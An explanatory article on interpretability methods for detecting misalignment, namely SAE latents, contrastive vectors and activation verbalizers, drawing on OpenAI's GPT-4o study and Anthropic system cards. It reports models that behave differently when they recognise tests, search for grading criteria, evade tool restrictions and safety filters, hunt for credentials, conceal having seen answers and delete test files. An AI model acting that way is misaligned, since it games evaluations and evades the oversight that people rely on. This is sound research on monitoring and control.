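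The latent was more informative when the team mixed good and bad training data. Its activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the data were bad, while misalignment didn't appear on the 44 prompts until the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Its activation also rose in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which showed no misalignment on the 44 prompts but was more deceptive in other tests. The latent might therefore reveal problems that a standard test misses. At 5% bad data, however, the rise may only show that the training data contain something bad, not that the model has become dangerous.

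An early warning would also have to work before anyone knew which behaviour to look for. When the team ranked latents using only examples from the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent came 58th and the three main sarcasm latents came between 45th and 73rd, so someone who read the descriptions of the top 75 could have found them. But two of the ten latents weren't in the top 1,000, and it is unclear how to test a latent's effect on a behaviour that nobody has identified.

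Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a relatively easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could trigger it reliably, and were looking for the effects of a short, narrow round of training. They report that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler ways of finding directions, but give no measured comparison. Their remedy, further training on 120 examples of secure code, removed almost all the misalignment and didn't need an SAE.

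### Signs that a model recognises a test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes the company's first use of mechanistic interpretability in a pre-release assessment. The company wanted to know whether the model behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. The model often wrote that it was being tested, but it could also recognise a test without mentioning it.

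The team compared the final model with an early snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, the latents whose activity rose most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fiction, and machine-generated text. For one set of scenarios, the team measured activity only on the prompts, so the rise couldn't have come from the model's own remarks about being tested. The latents that rose most also included ones for word fragments and for colons in structured data, and people had to decide which changes mattered.

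The team then suppressed ten latents related to fiction or testing, one at a time, and did the same with four contrastive vectors. Each vector is the difference between the model's activations on two short prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one.

| Scenarios | Mentions of a test, normal model | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions with one direction suppressed |
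|---|---|---|---|
| Varied temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0–9% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the varied temptations, suppressing ten random latents at the same strength caused no misaligned actions, so the effect doesn't come just from disturbing the model. But suppressing most of the directions individually caused five or fewer misaligned actions in 100 prompts. Even with the largest effect, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved slightly less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of cases.

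Anthropic concluded that the good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but it couldn't rule out that the directions also represent good behaviour itself. The four latents that stood out in the snapshot comparison only weakly predicted which unsteered runs of an early snapshot would go wrong.

The latents weren't clearly better than the contrastive vectors for this purpose. In longer simulated conversations, one latent and one contrastive vector stood out for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model released only to selected partners, it used three contrastive vectors and no latents (*System Card*, 2026).

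### Monitoring training transcripts

Anthropic also uses SAEs to search for misbehaviour during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. It monitored a fraction of the post-training transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6, as reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, and then applied the method on a larger scale to Mythos Preview. The later version works like this:

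1. List concepts of concern, such as deception, unsafe behaviour, cheating to obtain rewards, awareness of being tested, and distress.
2. Automatically write pairs of contrasting examples for each concept, and use them to find the matching latents. Add any latents that stood out in earlier investigations.
3. Regularly sample training transcripts and record each latent's highest activation in each one.
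4. Flag a transcript if that value is in the 99th percentile of a reference set.
5. Have Claude group the flagged transcripts, and remove groups in which the latent fired for an uninteresting reason, such as a story about a liar.
6. Filter the rest for worrying behaviour, and have people read the most worrying groups.

In one flagged transcript, Mythos Preview searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on, while a latent for strategic manipulation was active. In another, it got around a restriction on its tools. In a third, a bug had left it without the tool for deleting files, so it emptied some files instead, and a latent for guilt over wrongdoing was active. Emptying the files was a valid solution, but rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral ones. Anthropic fixed some of the training problems it found this way. It never trained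 the model directly on the latents' activity. Doing so might have taught the model to misbehave without activating them.

The threshold guarantees many flags even if nothing is wrong. Each latent exceeds its own 99th percentile on about 1% of ordinary transcripts, so $m$ independent latents would flag a share of

$$1 - 0.99^m.$$

For 50 latents, this is 39%. Longer transcripts are also more likely to be flagged, because the monitor uses the highest activation on any token. The number of flags is therefore a poor measure of how common misbehaviour is, and identifying actual misbehaviour depends mostly on the later filtering.

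Anthropic presents the flagged episodes as case studies and as evidence that monitoring a model's internals can be useful. It doesn't report how many flags were false alarms or how much misbehaviour the latents missed. It also doesn't compare the method with having Claude read the transcripts without the latents, or with linear probes trained on the same contrasting examples. The episodes show that the method can find real problems, but not that the SAE was needed to find them.

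### Amplifying a latent for unsafe code

An active latent for unsafe behaviour doesn't necessarily push the model towards that behaviour. In one episode, an early version of Mythos Preview lacked the credentials for a task and searched aggressively for ones it hadn't been given. A latent for unsafe and risky code was active at the time. When Anthropic amplified this latent, the model often stopped, called the task unsafe, and refused to continue. Suppressing the latent also reduced the searching, but then the model tried ordinary means and never considered looking for other credentials.

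In some other scenarios, moderately amplifying such a latent made the bad behaviour more common, and amplifying it further led to refusals. Anthropic thinks these latents represent both the forbidden act and the fact that it is bad. On this account, moderate amplification brings the act to the model's attention, so the model may carry it out, but with stronger amplification the negative association triggers a refusal.

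A simple calculation shows how both changes could reduce the behaviour. Suppose that at strength $s$, between 0 and 1, the model considers the act with probability $s$ and, having considered it, refuses with probability $s^2$. It then acts with probability

$$s\,(1 - s^2),$$

which is zero at both ends and highest at about $s = 0.58$. If a model starts near this peak, moving the latent in either direction makes the act less likely. The formula is invented, but it shows why one can't assume that turning down an "unsafe" latent will always make a model safer, or that turning it up will make it more dangerous.

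The direct evidence for the negative association is limited. The ten emotion directions most similar to the latent were all negative and intense, including hatred and disgust, but the highest cosine similarity was only 0.13.

Anthropic also tested which directions affect how often Mythos Preview takes destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. It tried SAE latents, along with emotion and persona vectors, which it builds by contrasting activations from different kinds of text or instructions. Only groups of emotion and persona vectors had reliable effects. Calm vectors made destructive actions more common, while frustration and caution vectors made them less common, apparently by leading the model to think longer before acting.

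### Checking one method against another

Because a latent's label can mislead, Anthropic often checks it against other evidence. In one test of Opus 4.6, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem. The correct answer was 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. Latents for deception were active, which suggested that the model might be lying. Anthropic traced the computations behind the answer and found that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this had outweighed the tool's result. The deception latents fired only after the model had written the number, so they couldn't have caused the false statement. They do suggest that the model then represented the statement as misleading. Anthropic found further support for that interpretation when it had the model write the user's next turn, in which the user asked whether the model was sure.

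For Mythos Preview, the main check was an activation verbalizer, which works much like the first half of a natural language autoencoder. Its output can also contain invented details, so Anthropic gives more weight to ideas that appear in it repeatedly. In one case, the model planned a workaround after a safety filter blocked an action. Latents for evasion and secrecy fired, but the verbalizer's output suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. The latents therefore showed that the model represented what it was doing as evasion, but not that it represented the evasion as wrong.

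The absence of an active latent is only weak evidence that the model isn't representing a concept, because latents often miss cases. Mythos Preview once came across an answer it was supposed to avoid, then concealed that it had seen it. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search that revealed the answer, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the discovery was accidental. In a different task, the model deleted a test file. The verbalizer's output mentioned grading on about 10% of tokens, but the team found no latent for awareness of the grader. Anthropic suspects that its SAE was too small to have learned one.

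As a control, Anthropic ran the verbalizer on ordinary coding sessions. It found signs that the model recognised a test in about 0.3% of the model's turns, compared with at least 7.6% in simulated safety audits. A similar comparison for the SAE latents would show how often they give false positives. The verbalizer's results correlated only weakly with those of a contrastive vector for test awareness, and Anthropic's detailed examples are ones that both methods flagged.

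The researchers couldn't explain how post-training had changed the model's misbehaviour. Cheating and overeager actions had become more common, but the effects of individual latents often changed during training and had no clear relation to how much the latents' activity rose or fell. In some cases, a plain text search of the training data was more helpful, because it found examples that had rewarded the behaviour. In the GPT-4o study, the same kind of comparison had worked well after a short round of fine-tuning.

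### How far this differs from Google DeepMind's view

Anthropic has continued to study its models' internals before release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports cases in which the model recognised a test without saying so or knowingly made something up. Verbalizers and contrastive vectors can reveal both behaviours, so these findings alone don't show that Anthropic still relies on SAEs.

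Google DeepMind's team deprioritised SAEs but still saw a use for them in exploring puzzling behaviour, which is compatible with much of what OpenAI and Anthropic have done with them. The DeepMind team also preferred to use labelled data once a concept is known. Anthropic's move from latents to contrastive vectors for suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested fits that preference.

The practical disagreement is clearest in transcript monitoring. Anthropic starts with named concepts and already has contrasting examples of each, and Google DeepMind found that linear probes work better than latents in that situation. Latents may still be more convenient, because one SAE covers many concepts and a reviewer can read the text that activates each latent. A few false alarms also matter less when Claude and then people check the results. Finding out whether these advantages make up for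 what the latents miss would require running both methods on the same transcripts.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also disagree about how much effort SAEs deserve. After studying GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI were more optimistic about SAEs and encouraged others to invest in similar methods, because the latents had quickly given them ideas to test. Their study didn't measure whether SAEs could beat simpler methods at a useful task, which was the question Google DeepMind had asked.
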